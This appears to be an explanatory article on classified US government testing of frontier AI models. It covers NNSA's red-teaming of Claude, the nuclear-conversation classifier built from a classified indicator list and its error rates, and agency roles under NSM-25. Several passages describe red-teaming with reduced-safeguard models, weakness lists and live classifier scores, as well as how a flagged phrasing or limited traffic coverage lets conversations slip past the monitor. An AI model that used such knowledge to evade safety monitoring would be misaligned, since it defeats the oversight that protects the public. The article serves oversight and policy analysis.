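# Classified US government testing of frontier AI models

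## What classified testing is and what it requires

Classified testing means testing an AI model where the questions, answers, results or computer network are official secrets. US national-security agencies have tested commercial frontier models this way since 2024. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop them. The agencies want to know whether a model could, for example, help someone build a nuclear weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid.

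The work began in April 2024, when nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy started testing Anthropic's Claude models. A national security memorandum brought in more agencies that October, and in 2026 the National Security Agency took charge of a secret benchmark (a fixed set of tests that yields a score) for models' skill at cyberattacks. Other governments want the same information about these models, and Britain has its own testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Secrecy law affects what the US government gets that other governments do not, as do practical matters such as which version of a model a tester receives and whose computers it runs on.

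These US bodies do most of the work:

- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. It also works to keep nuclear weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other states.
- The Energy Department's national laboratories are large research centres. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia do NNSA's weapons research and have the computers for it.
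- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the Department of Defense.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, founded as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed in June 2025. It negotiates testing agreements with developers and convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government.
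- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks.

### Why some tests have to be secret

Grading a model's answers about nuclear weapons requires knowing the correct answers, and for the questions that matter most, those answers are classified. Anthropic said it worked with NNSA because the information is so sensitive that a private company struggles to evaluate the risk alone.

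Suppose testers ask a model ten questions about one step in designing a weapon, and it answers all ten confidently. An uncleared grader, such as a university physicist, can check each answer for sound physics and compare it with the open literature. She accepts six answers as plausible and rejects four. A cleared grader at a weapons laboratory checks the same ten against the true answers and finds two correct. The physicist accepted one of these but rejected the other because it contradicts a published account that is wrong. The physicist's score of six out of ten is three times the true figure, and she missed half of the correct answers. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a panel of outside experts cannot fix the problem by being more careful, since checking the open literature more closely would not have led her to accept the correct answer she rejected.

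The cleared grader also cannot send her the marked sheet. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming the technical accuracy of such information when it appears in public, because their comment can do more damage than the publication did. Marking a model's answer correct would confirm it in the same way. A total score, such as two out of ten, reveals much less, but a would-be weapon builder could still use it to judge how far to trust the model.

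Only some nuclear questions need classified testing. Officials presume that basic physics, the general effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are not secret. They presume that detailed weapon designs, the behaviour of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion and the details of critical production steps are secret. A grader without a security clearance can mark much of a nuclear test, but the part that bears most directly on building a weapon requires a cleared grader.

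If a model writes code to break into a computer, a tester can run the code on a practice machine and see whether it works, so cyber testing, unlike weapon-design testing, needs no secret answer key. The argument for secrecy in cyber testing is about protecting the test itself. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, accepts that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. But in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that it also keeps the public from learning the threshold or how consistently officials apply it. Her objection is stronger for cyber than for weapon design, because an agency can keep cyber test questions private and still publish scores, as makers of ordinary benchmarks often do. Publishing a marked set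 of weapon-design answers would reveal the secrets.

### Levels, clearances and Restricted Data

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set the rules for ordinary secrets, which the government calls national security information. An official marks information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. In each case the official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

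A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. The finding of eligibility is usually called a clearance, and it permits someone to handle secrets up to a stated level. Sites need a similar permission. The last condition, called need-to-know, applies whatever a person's clearance level. For example, an analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies satellites has no right to read the results of a test of Claude on nuclear topics.

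NOFORN, short for "no foreign dissemination", is a marking that officials add to a classification level. It bars release to foreign governments and foreign nationals, so a British official with the highest British clearance cannot read a document marked Secret and NOFORN. When ordinary classified information has no such marking, Obama's order lets agencies share it with a foreign government under the applicable law and directives, or with the consent of the agency that produced it.

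Nuclear-weapons information has a legal regime of its own. Restricted Data, a category that Congress created in 1946 and kept in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, apart from whatever the government has since removed from the category. The same three levels apply, so a document can be both Secret and Restricted Data. The differences lie elsewhere:

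| | Ordinary secrets | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An executive order, which a president can replace | An act of Congress |
| New information | Not secret until an authorised official decides that it is | Presumed secret until the Energy Department decides |
| Information that a private party produces on its own | Outside the system | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make it secret, in writing |
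| Expiry | A set date, usually within 25 years | Never automatic |
| Release abroad | Possible with the producing agency's consent | Subject to separate limits on transmission to other countries |

A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified despite its name. It covers information, mostly about the military use of nuclear weapons, that the Energy and Defense Departments have jointly moved out of Restricted Data so that the armed forces can handle it more like ordinary classified information. The definition in the Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* keeps the Restricted Data limits on sending it to other countries.

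The rows on new and private information matter for AI because a model can generate text that no official has reviewed. On a plain reading of the rules, an answer that a customer gets from a company's servers is private information and would become Restricted Data only with the signature of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. An answer that NNSA staff elicit in an official test looks more like government information, so the presumption of secrecy would cover it as soon as it appeared. This is an inference from general rules that date from 2018, before any of these models existed.

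A model trained only on public text can still produce classified information. Under both systems, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, information can also remain classified after it leaks into the open literature. A developer without clearance cannot recognise such information in a model's output.

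### Red-teaming and models without safeguards

Both red-teaming and benchmarking can be secret. In red-teaming, experts try to draw harmful output or behaviour from a model to find its weaknesses, choosing each question based on the last answer. In benchmarking, testers put the same questions to every model so that they can compare scores.

Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and most also run classifiers, separate programs that scan questions and answers and block the most dangerous ones. These safeguards interfere with testing. If a model refuses to discuss weapon design, the tester can't tell how much it knows, and somebody else may later find a way around the refusal. To avoid this problem, developers can supply a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all of the refusals and filters removed. They do so frequently, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements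 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

The fullest public description of such access is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic gave testers model versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected one and then refine it against stronger defences. It also provided "helpful-only" variants, which comply with whatever the user asks, for measuring capability and scoring how harmful an output was. Testers also received documents on how the safeguards work, lists of known weaknesses, and live classifier scores that showed how close an attempt had come to getting past the classifiers.

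Anthropic gave all this to the British institute as well as the American one, so any advantage the US government has must come from what its staff can ask an unprotected model and how they can grade the answers. People other than testers sometimes have a less restricted version too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with a different level of safeguards.

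### The four requirements

Classified testing requires an agreement with the developer, a secure network that can run the model, testers with security clearances, and rules on what those testers may tell the developer and the public.

Testing starts with an agreement because developers have taken part voluntarily. The agreement has to settle which version of the model the government receives, in what state, and whether it receives it before release (pre-deployment testing) or after. The agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover both periods, and NIST describes them as supporting tests in classified environments. Such a clause permits classified testing but does not show that any has happened.

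The network has to be secure enough for classified information and powerful enough to run a frontier model, and one facility seldom meets both requirements. Obama required agencies to ensure that any system handling secrets keeps unauthorised people out and protects the information from tampering, which in practice means cutting it off from the public internet. A frontier model needs racks of specialised chips, and developers normally serve it over the internet. Testing therefore requires someone to install the chips in a secure facility or secure a facility that already has them.

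A good tester needs a security clearance, knowledge of the subject (weapon physics or network intrusion, for example), and the skill to get the best out of a language model. Few people have all three, so agencies put together teams. In Anthropic's experience, government experts in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling could evaluate specific attacks and defences when paired with machine-learning specialists.

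Rules on disclosure are the hardest part to get right. The developer cannot fix the model if testers tell it nothing, but explaining exactly which answers were dangerous and why would reveal classified information. Anthropic found that NNSA had to protect classified information while the company had to protect its users' data. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs in nuclear conversations at a classification level that it could share. Anthropic built a filter from the list and tested it on artificial prompts, so neither side had to show the other the information it was protecting. This method produces a usable filter from classified work, but the company has to take the list largely on trust.

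The public learns less. When Anthropic announced the NNSA pilot, it disclosed no findings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Hickok suspects that even some developers will not learn their own results under the cyber benchmark if their staff lack clearances. This much secrecy is partly a choice. Both sets of classification rules encourage officials to put the secret part of a document in a separate annex so that the rest can circulate, and forbid them to classify anything to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. Outsiders cannot easily check whether officials have complied.

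### Where the model runs

A tester can reach a model in three ways, and the choice decides who sees what.

One way to test a model is on the developer's own servers. The tester sends questions to the company's data centre and gets answers back. The company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run the model independently. It can switch off a particular safeguard for the tester or install a new prototype overnight. But the questions and answers pass through the company's machines, where its engineers could in principle read them. A tester cannot send classified questions unless the data centre and those engineers have the right clearances, and even a series of unclassified questions may reveal what the agency is worried about. The government also has to trust the company about which version of the model is answering.

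Another way is to put a copy of the model inside a cloud that the government has approved for classified information. Amazon Web Services helped prepare Claude for government use in this way, and Axios reported that Anthropic believed the NNSA tests were the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. The questions and answers stay on the secure network, so developer staff without clearance cannot see how the model is being used. The developer also has to trust the cloud operator to guard the model's weights, which sit on machines outside the developer's premises. Government testers do not necessarily get access to the weights, since a cloud customer can normally question a hosted model without being able to copy its files. Updates are slower because someone must transfer each new version to the isolated network, so testers may be examining an older model than the one the public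 is using.

An agency can also run the model on its own hardware. *Los Alamos Puts OpenAI Models to Work on Venado Supercomputer* (Werner, 2025) describes a government machine that moved to a classified network in 2025 and now runs OpenAI's reasoning models for researchers at all three NNSA laboratories. The effect on the questions and answers is the same as in an approved cloud, but the government owns the machine, so it doesn't have to trust a cloud company.

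A developer can keep control of a model's safeguards after the model is moved, wherever the servers are, if the contract provides for it and the developer's own cleared staff can reach the servers. For example, OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) allows deployment only in the cloud, and OpenAI continues to run and update the classifiers itself.

The choice also affects foreign access. A developer can open its own servers to any government, and can offer the British and US governments the same model on the same day. But the British institute cannot simply log in to a US Top Secret network, and US law separately restricts what Americans may pass on from it.

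### Testing a model and using it

Testing a model for danger and using it for intelligence work both require a model on a classified network, and the same secure installation can serve both purposes. NNSA staff red-team Claude to learn what harm it could do, while an intelligence analyst might use it to summarise reports. The two kinds of project often appear around the same time. Within about a week in November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon and the data company Palantir to supply Claude to US intelligence agencies, and then made the NNSA tests public.

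The version of a model can suggest whether an agency is testing it or using it. Testers often ask for the safeguards to be removed, while users usually get a model with at least some of them in place. OpenAI, for example, states that it does not provide the Department of War with "guardrails off" models. But a less restricted model doesn't prove that testing is under way, because agencies that defend or attack networks may want one for their daily work too.

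The Energy Department's laboratories both test frontier models for danger and use them for research. OpenAI and nine of the laboratories held an event where more than 1,000 scientists tried frontier models on scientific work, and Los Alamos has models on its supercomputer for national-security research. Neither project is a safety test, though a scientist may well notice something alarming while using the models. A report that a model is on a Top Secret network is therefore weak evidence that anyone has examined it for danger. It would be better evidence if it identified the agency that did the testing, the risk it tested for and the version of the model its staff received.

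## 2023 to 2025: the nuclear agency tests Claude in a Top Secret cloud

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI (Federal Register, 2023). Among other things, it directed the Energy Department to build tools for testing AI models and required developers to report on their most powerful ones. Half a year later, the department's nuclear agency, NNSA, was red-teaming Claude.

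### What Biden ordered

The Secretary of Energy had 270 days, until late July 2024, to plan the department's own evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities equipped for rigorous, repeatable tests), and had to carry out the plan as far as the law and the budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could generate output that amounted to a nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threat. They also had to work on the somewhat more capable models that would follow the current ones. Biden restricted the work to guarding against these threats and also ordered the department to develop guardrails that would reduce them.

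Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to direct the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire nuclear weapons. A model meets the definition even if its developer supplies it with safeguards against such uses.

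Companies had to tell the government about:

- their training of such models, planned or under way, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-teaming under guidance that NIST was to write, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters theoretically capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. A cluster with that capacity would take about eleven and a half days at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, and real training runs are much slower. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report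 any foreign person using their services to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks.

None of these provisions required a company to give the government a model to test. Companies ran their own tests and reported the results. Until NIST finished its guidance, the reports had to cover any red-teaming the company had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and models that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons were not on that interim list, and few companies could have reported much about them anyway, since they lacked the secret answers needed to grade a nuclear test. The Energy Department had the answers and had been told to build tests, but it still needed a developer to volunteer a model.

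### NNSA starts testing Claude

Anthropic volunteered a model. In April 2024, NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model released the month before, Axios reported that November. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a technical report released with those models in May 2025, dates the formal partnership to February 2024. Perhaps the two sides agreed terms in February and started testing in April, although Anthropic has also given April as the start of the partnership. On either date, the work began before Biden's July deadline and months before the October 2024 memorandum that called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test models in classified settings.

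The copy of Claude ran in a Top Secret environment so that NNSA staff could ask it classified questions. Anthropic does not say in its accounts of the programme whether this copy still refused dangerous requests. This matters because refusals would have kept the testers from finding out how much Claude knew.

NNSA then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024, under a pilot that ran until February 2025. Both models were on public sale while NNSA tested them, so the pilot looks more like a study of what Claude could do than a check that Anthropic had to pass before release. Anthropic said the evaluations continued after February 2025 but did not name the later models. The Opus 4 card describes the partnership in general terms and does not state that NNSA had tested Opus 4.

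Wendin Smith, who oversaw NNSA's counterterrorism and counterproliferation work, was the agency's spokesperson on the subject. She told Axios that national security required testing whether AI could generate outputs that might represent nuclear or radiological risks. Her wording is close to Biden's instruction to the Energy Department, which suggests that NNSA saw the pilot as part of carrying out the order. Her job also suggests that NNSA was concerned about terrorists and new nuclear states rather than the existing nuclear powers.

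Axios wondered at the time whether such partnerships would continue under the next president. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the arrangement between NNSA and Anthropic was voluntary and did not depend on the order. They kept working together and announced a joint product in August.

### What Anthropic learned from the tests

Anthropic does no nuclear testing of its own. According to the Opus 4 card, NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive nuclear information, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

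The same card shows how much a developer can publish about a comparable danger, biological weapons. It describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while people who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would be acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would mean significant extra risk. Because Anthropic published these numbers, readers can dispute the thresholds or object to the small groups. Anthropic withholds some biological results too, but it devotes more than a dozen pages to biological testing, compared with one paragraph for nuclear testing.

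These biological results led Anthropic to release Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of protections. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold covers all four kinds, but the evidence Anthropic gives for crossing it is biological. It is not public whether or how NNSA's metrics contributed to the decision.

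The card also helps show what foreign governments could learn. Anthropic drew on analysis by both the American and British AI institutes for chemical weapons, but it names only NNSA for nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it gives its full assessment of these risks to the outside partners that test its models before release, and UK AISI has been one of those partners. But even if Anthropic sent the British everything it has about Claude's nuclear knowledge, and NNSA did not object, they would receive only summary figures and advice, because NNSA keeps the questions, the answers and the reasons for the grades.

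### How a secret finding changes a public product

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began developing the sort of guardrail that Biden's order had described. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.

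For example, suppose a cleared tester finds that Claude gets one secret production detail right. NNSA cannot tell Anthropic which detail, but it can put the broad subject that contains it on the list, along with a dozen others in which Claude got nothing right. Anthropic's engineers then build a filter that flags weapon-related questions on all thirteen subjects. The filter covers the dangerous detail, although nobody at Anthropic knows which subject contains it.

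The filter also avoids the grading problem because it only has to recognise what the user seems to be trying to do. Engineers can build it without seeing any correct answers.

NNSA gives away less by listing broader subjects, but the filter will then flag students and engineers with ordinary questions more often. With a broad list, Anthropic also cannot tell whether an entry reflects something alarming in the tests or NNSA added it as a precaution, so it cannot easily decide which entries to drop if the filter flags too much.

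Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. A spokesperson told FedScoop that they tested it on artificial prompts to protect users' privacy (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*). NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, each with an expected label of harmful or benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked that the scores matched the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on their comments and repeated the process.

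When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it was already running on Claude traffic. The only performance figure in the announcement was 96% accuracy in preliminary testing.

### What 96% accuracy means

In a longer technical post, Anthropic reported that the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. FedScoop reported that there were more than 300 prompts.

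These percentages give a rough count of the benign prompts. The classifier's only mistakes were the 5.2% of concerning prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts. If *h* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then 0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* is about 0.73. In a set of 300, that is about 219 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones, with about 11 misses.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the classifier because it depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless conversations. A useless classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73% on Anthropic's prompts. On real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless, one that flagged nothing would score above 99%. The detection rate and the false-positive rate are much more useful.

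Zero false positives in about 81 benign prompts is only limited evidence that the classifier's false-positive rate is low. If the classifier wrongly flags a proportion *p* of benign prompts, the probability that it flags none out of 81 is (1 − *p*)⁸¹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.6%. The test is therefore compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 3.6%, by the usual 95% standard. Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts with no false flags to lower that limit to 0.1%. The detection rate is also uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 91% to 97%.

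These ranges account only for sampling error, and assume that the prompts resemble what people really type. Anthropic says that its artificial prompts were clear examples of one kind or the other, and that real conversations often fall in between. It also describes several rounds of testing and adjustment, but does not state whether the final figures came from prompts it had kept out of that process. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, the company used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If these were the same prompts, the published figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy.

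### A million conversations

False-positive rates matter because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are concerning. This rate is purely illustrative, as Anthropic has not published the real one. With a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier catches about 95 of the 100 and misses 5. How useful the 95 are depends on how many harmless conversations it flags along with them:

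| False-positive rate | False alarms in a million conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All |
| 0.01% | 100 | About half |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 9% |
| 3.6% | 36,000 | About 0.3% |

All four rows are consistent with Anthropic's test result. Every flag in the top row deserves a careful look, while in the bottom row a reviewer would read about 380 flagged conversations to find one that mattered.

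The bottom row is almost certainly too pessimistic. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, since the classifier has to tell harmless nuclear conversations from harmful ones, and a request for a recipe is much less likely to trigger it. Suppose that only 10,000 of the million conversations touch on anything nuclear (another illustrative figure) and that the 3.6% rate applies only to those. There would then be about 360 false alarms, and one flag in five would be correct, which a small team could handle.

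Someone who finds a phrasing that gets past the classifier, as in the 5 misses, can use it again, so ten attempts by the same person are not ten independent checks. Coverage is a bigger limit. Anthropic described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of Claude traffic, and Axios called the amount limited. If that percentage was 10% (again, an illustrative figure) and Anthropic picked the conversations at random, the classifier would catch 9 or 10 of the 100 concerning ones.

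### What happened on real traffic

On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing current events during a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Anthropic found these mistakes with a tool it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context allowed the tool to correctly identify these conversations as discussions of the news.

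A flag starts a review, so false alarms do less harm than they would if each one cut off a physics student doing coursework. The classifier's error rates also don't describe the whole system, because the summarization step may clear some conversations it should have kept. Anthropic gives no figures for that.

Anthropic has one piece of evidence that the classifier caught real attempts. It flagged deliberately alarming prompts that some of Anthropic's own red-teamers sent Claude during routine work, without knowing the classifier was running. These prompts are a better test than the synthetic ones in one respect, because nobody wrote them with the classifier in mind. But the red-teamers were professionals trying to look dangerous, while someone with a real interest in weapons would try to look like a student. Anthropic also does not say how many such prompts there were or whether the classifier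 missed any.

### Was there a danger to filter?

The test with 300 prompts measured whether the classifier's results matched NNSA's view of which conversations look worrying, but it did not measure whether Claude's answers would have helped anyone. A classifier can be good at spotting conversations about nuclear weapons even if Claude's answers contain nothing useful about them. Evidence of a real threat would have to show that people get further towards a weapon with Claude than without it.

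A chatbot probably would not get would-be bomb builders much further, because a lot of the information was available before chatbots. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. If a self-described below-average physics student could do that in a library, a chatbot that explains the same physics adds little. A builder would also need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot cannot supply.

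Phillips's case can also support the opposite conclusion. He had several years of physics and the patience to collect scattered facts and fit them together. A language model can do that work for people who have neither. The government classified his design, evidently because it thought the design was more dangerous than the public sources it came from. On this view, Claude's ability to assemble public facts and correct a user's mistakes is a bigger worry than the chance that it will reveal a secret.

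The two sides disagree about how much of the difficulty is knowledge and how much is materials and practical skill. A controlled trial like Anthropic's biological one would help settle the knowledge part. One group would work with Claude and another without it, and cleared experts would mark the results. Anthropic describes NNSA's work as red-teaming and evaluation, so outsiders can't tell from that description whether NNSA ever made this comparison. Without it, even correct answers to every question would not show that Claude helps, since the same answers might be in a textbook.

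Anthropic still argues that, as models improve, developers should watch whether they can give people dangerous technical knowledge, and that nuclear conversations are rare but serious enough to justify special care. In October 2024, six months into the NNSA tests, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to the cyber and weapons risks it had warned about a year earlier, in a passage that Princeton CITP quotes. The passage treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so it does not show what NNSA found. Similarly, Smith at NNSA spoke of the need to test whether models generate dangerous outputs, but did not claim that Claude had done so.

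These are sound reasons to test and to build a cheap filter, but they are not evidence that Claude was dangerous. Anthropic says that NNSA's red-teaming informed the list of indicators, which is compatible with two histories. NNSA may have found Claude giving accurate answers that it should not have had, and wanted them stopped. Or it may have found nothing much and written down what a proliferator would ask, as a precaution for future models. The public evidence does not favour either account, so neither the classifier nor the lack of an alarm shows whether Claude knew nuclear secrets.

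### What stayed secret

Anthropic's announcements about the NNSA work, and its card for Opus 4, leave out nearly everything that would settle the matter. They do not give:

- how many questions NNSA asked, on which subjects, and how Claude scored;
- whether Claude ever generated classified information;
- whether later models did better than Claude 3 Sonnet;
- what result would have led NNSA to advise against a release.

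The missing details about the classifier are its indicators, the test prompts, the share of traffic covered, and the number of flags on real conversations.

Some of this information has to stay secret, such as the scores on particular weapons questions. The share of traffic that the classifier monitors seems less useful to a foreign weapons programme, although someone trying to evade the classifier might want to know it. The number of false flags wouldn't help anyone build or hide anything, and publishing it would let outsiders fill in the corresponding row of the table above.

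In November 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. By May 2025 it said its practice was not to publish the results. It could still have shared them privately, but there is no public indication of what it shared or with whom.

### Other developers, and the break with Anthropic

Anthropic said it would share its approach to the classifier as a blueprint for competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. The forum now runs a programme on nuclear risks, where members work on shared descriptions of the threat, evaluations and countermeasures. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on the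 subject could spread dangerous information, and says that material will be released only after experts have reviewed it. The only news item on the page is the Axios report on Anthropic's classifier, but another company may have built something similar without announcing it.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is an arrangement for using its models, not testing them. In January 2025 it agreed to make them available to about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories, including the three that do NNSA's weapons research. Part of the work was on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on safety. A cleared researcher with a need to know can look at a classified use directly, which avoids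 a difficulty that Anthropic and NNSA had to solve with a specially written list. The researcher still can't share what they learn with uncleared colleagues.

After the Energy Department launched its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, Anthropic wrote in a post on cyber defence that it "has previously worked" with NNSA on nuclear evaluations and countermeasures. Anthropic also listed itself among the companies taking part in Genesis. The phrase "has previously worked" may mean that the testing had finished, or only that it had begun some time before.

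On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order followed a dispute over safeguards that O'Brien and Toropin, in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety* (2026), called unusually public. The Energy Department was already using Claude widely. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, Salem reported in a nuclear trade newsletter article, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

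It is unclear from public reporting whether NNSA stopped testing Claude as a result. An order to stop using a company's models has no obvious exception for testing, which also requires running them. Taken literally, the order would have ended the government's longest-running nuclear tests of a frontier model while Anthropic continued selling Claude to the public.

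## August to November 2024: the memorandum that divided testing among agencies

On 29 August 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI the following year) announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind between the US government and industry. NNSA was already testing Claude on a secret network, but the press did not report those tests until November, so the agreements were the first the public heard about.

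### The August 2024 agreements

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that lets the institute receive its major new models before and after their public release. The companies and the institute also agreed to study how to measure a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. Sixteen companies, including these two, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The new agreements went further by allowing officials to examine the models, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

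The text of the two memoranda does not appear to be public, so the announcement is the main source on their contents. It doesn't specify which models count as "major", how long before a release the institute gets them, or whether the models' safeguards are still on. It also doesn't specify whether the institute may share a model or its test results with other agencies, which became important two months later. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes such memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could break its promise to supply models without breaching a contract.

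Britain was ahead of the United States in this kind of testing. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and shared the results with the American institute under an agreement between the two bodies. After August both institutes could test models themselves. They jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October, less than eight weeks after the August announcement, and published an overview of their findings in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

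### What the memorandum did not do

President Biden signed the national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024, and President Trump rescinded it in June 2026. Much of it concerns chips, hiring and the government's own use of AI. The rules on testing are in section 3.3 (White House, 2024).

In the memorandum, Biden made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers of frontier models and gave it the lead on voluntary, unclassified testing. He gave classified testing to the security agencies. The White House's fact sheet from the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), calls the institute industry's "primary port of contact" and mentions the security agencies only as its partners. This can give the impression that the institute was in charge of all government testing of frontier models.

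Some summaries describe the institute's role too narrowly. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) merges two of the memorandum's sentences, which makes the institute seem to be a contact only for unclassified tests. The memorandum doesn't limit its role this way. Biden also told the security agencies to coordinate their classified tests with the institute, and he wanted it to tell developers about dangers that other agencies found.

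### The institute's share

Clauses (a) and (b) of section 3.3 give the reasons for testing: AI systems could do serious harm through misuse or accident, and the government needs reliable ways to find out what these systems can do.

Clause (c) required the institute to build a permanent capacity to lead unclassified tests before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and autonomy (a system's ability to act without human direction). Biden excluded nuclear risk and assigned it to the Energy Department. The unclassified tests could also cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate, subjects that do not appear among the classified tests.

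Clause (d) separates safety testing from procurement. If the NSA wants to use a model to translate intercepted messages, the institute has no say in its testing the model for that job, even before public release. If the NSA wants to know whether the same model could help a criminal break into a water company's computers, the rest of section 3.3 applies and the institute is supposed to get the results.

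Clause (e) lists what the institute had to produce. It had to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, checking whether they could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- behave maliciously without human direction;
- automate the development of other models with these capabilities.

The official text requires these tests only before release, although the law firm Covington describes them as taking place both before and after. The institute also had to issue guidance for developers on measuring and managing such risks, and to develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Covington notes that NIST had already published a first draft of guidance on misuse in July 2024.

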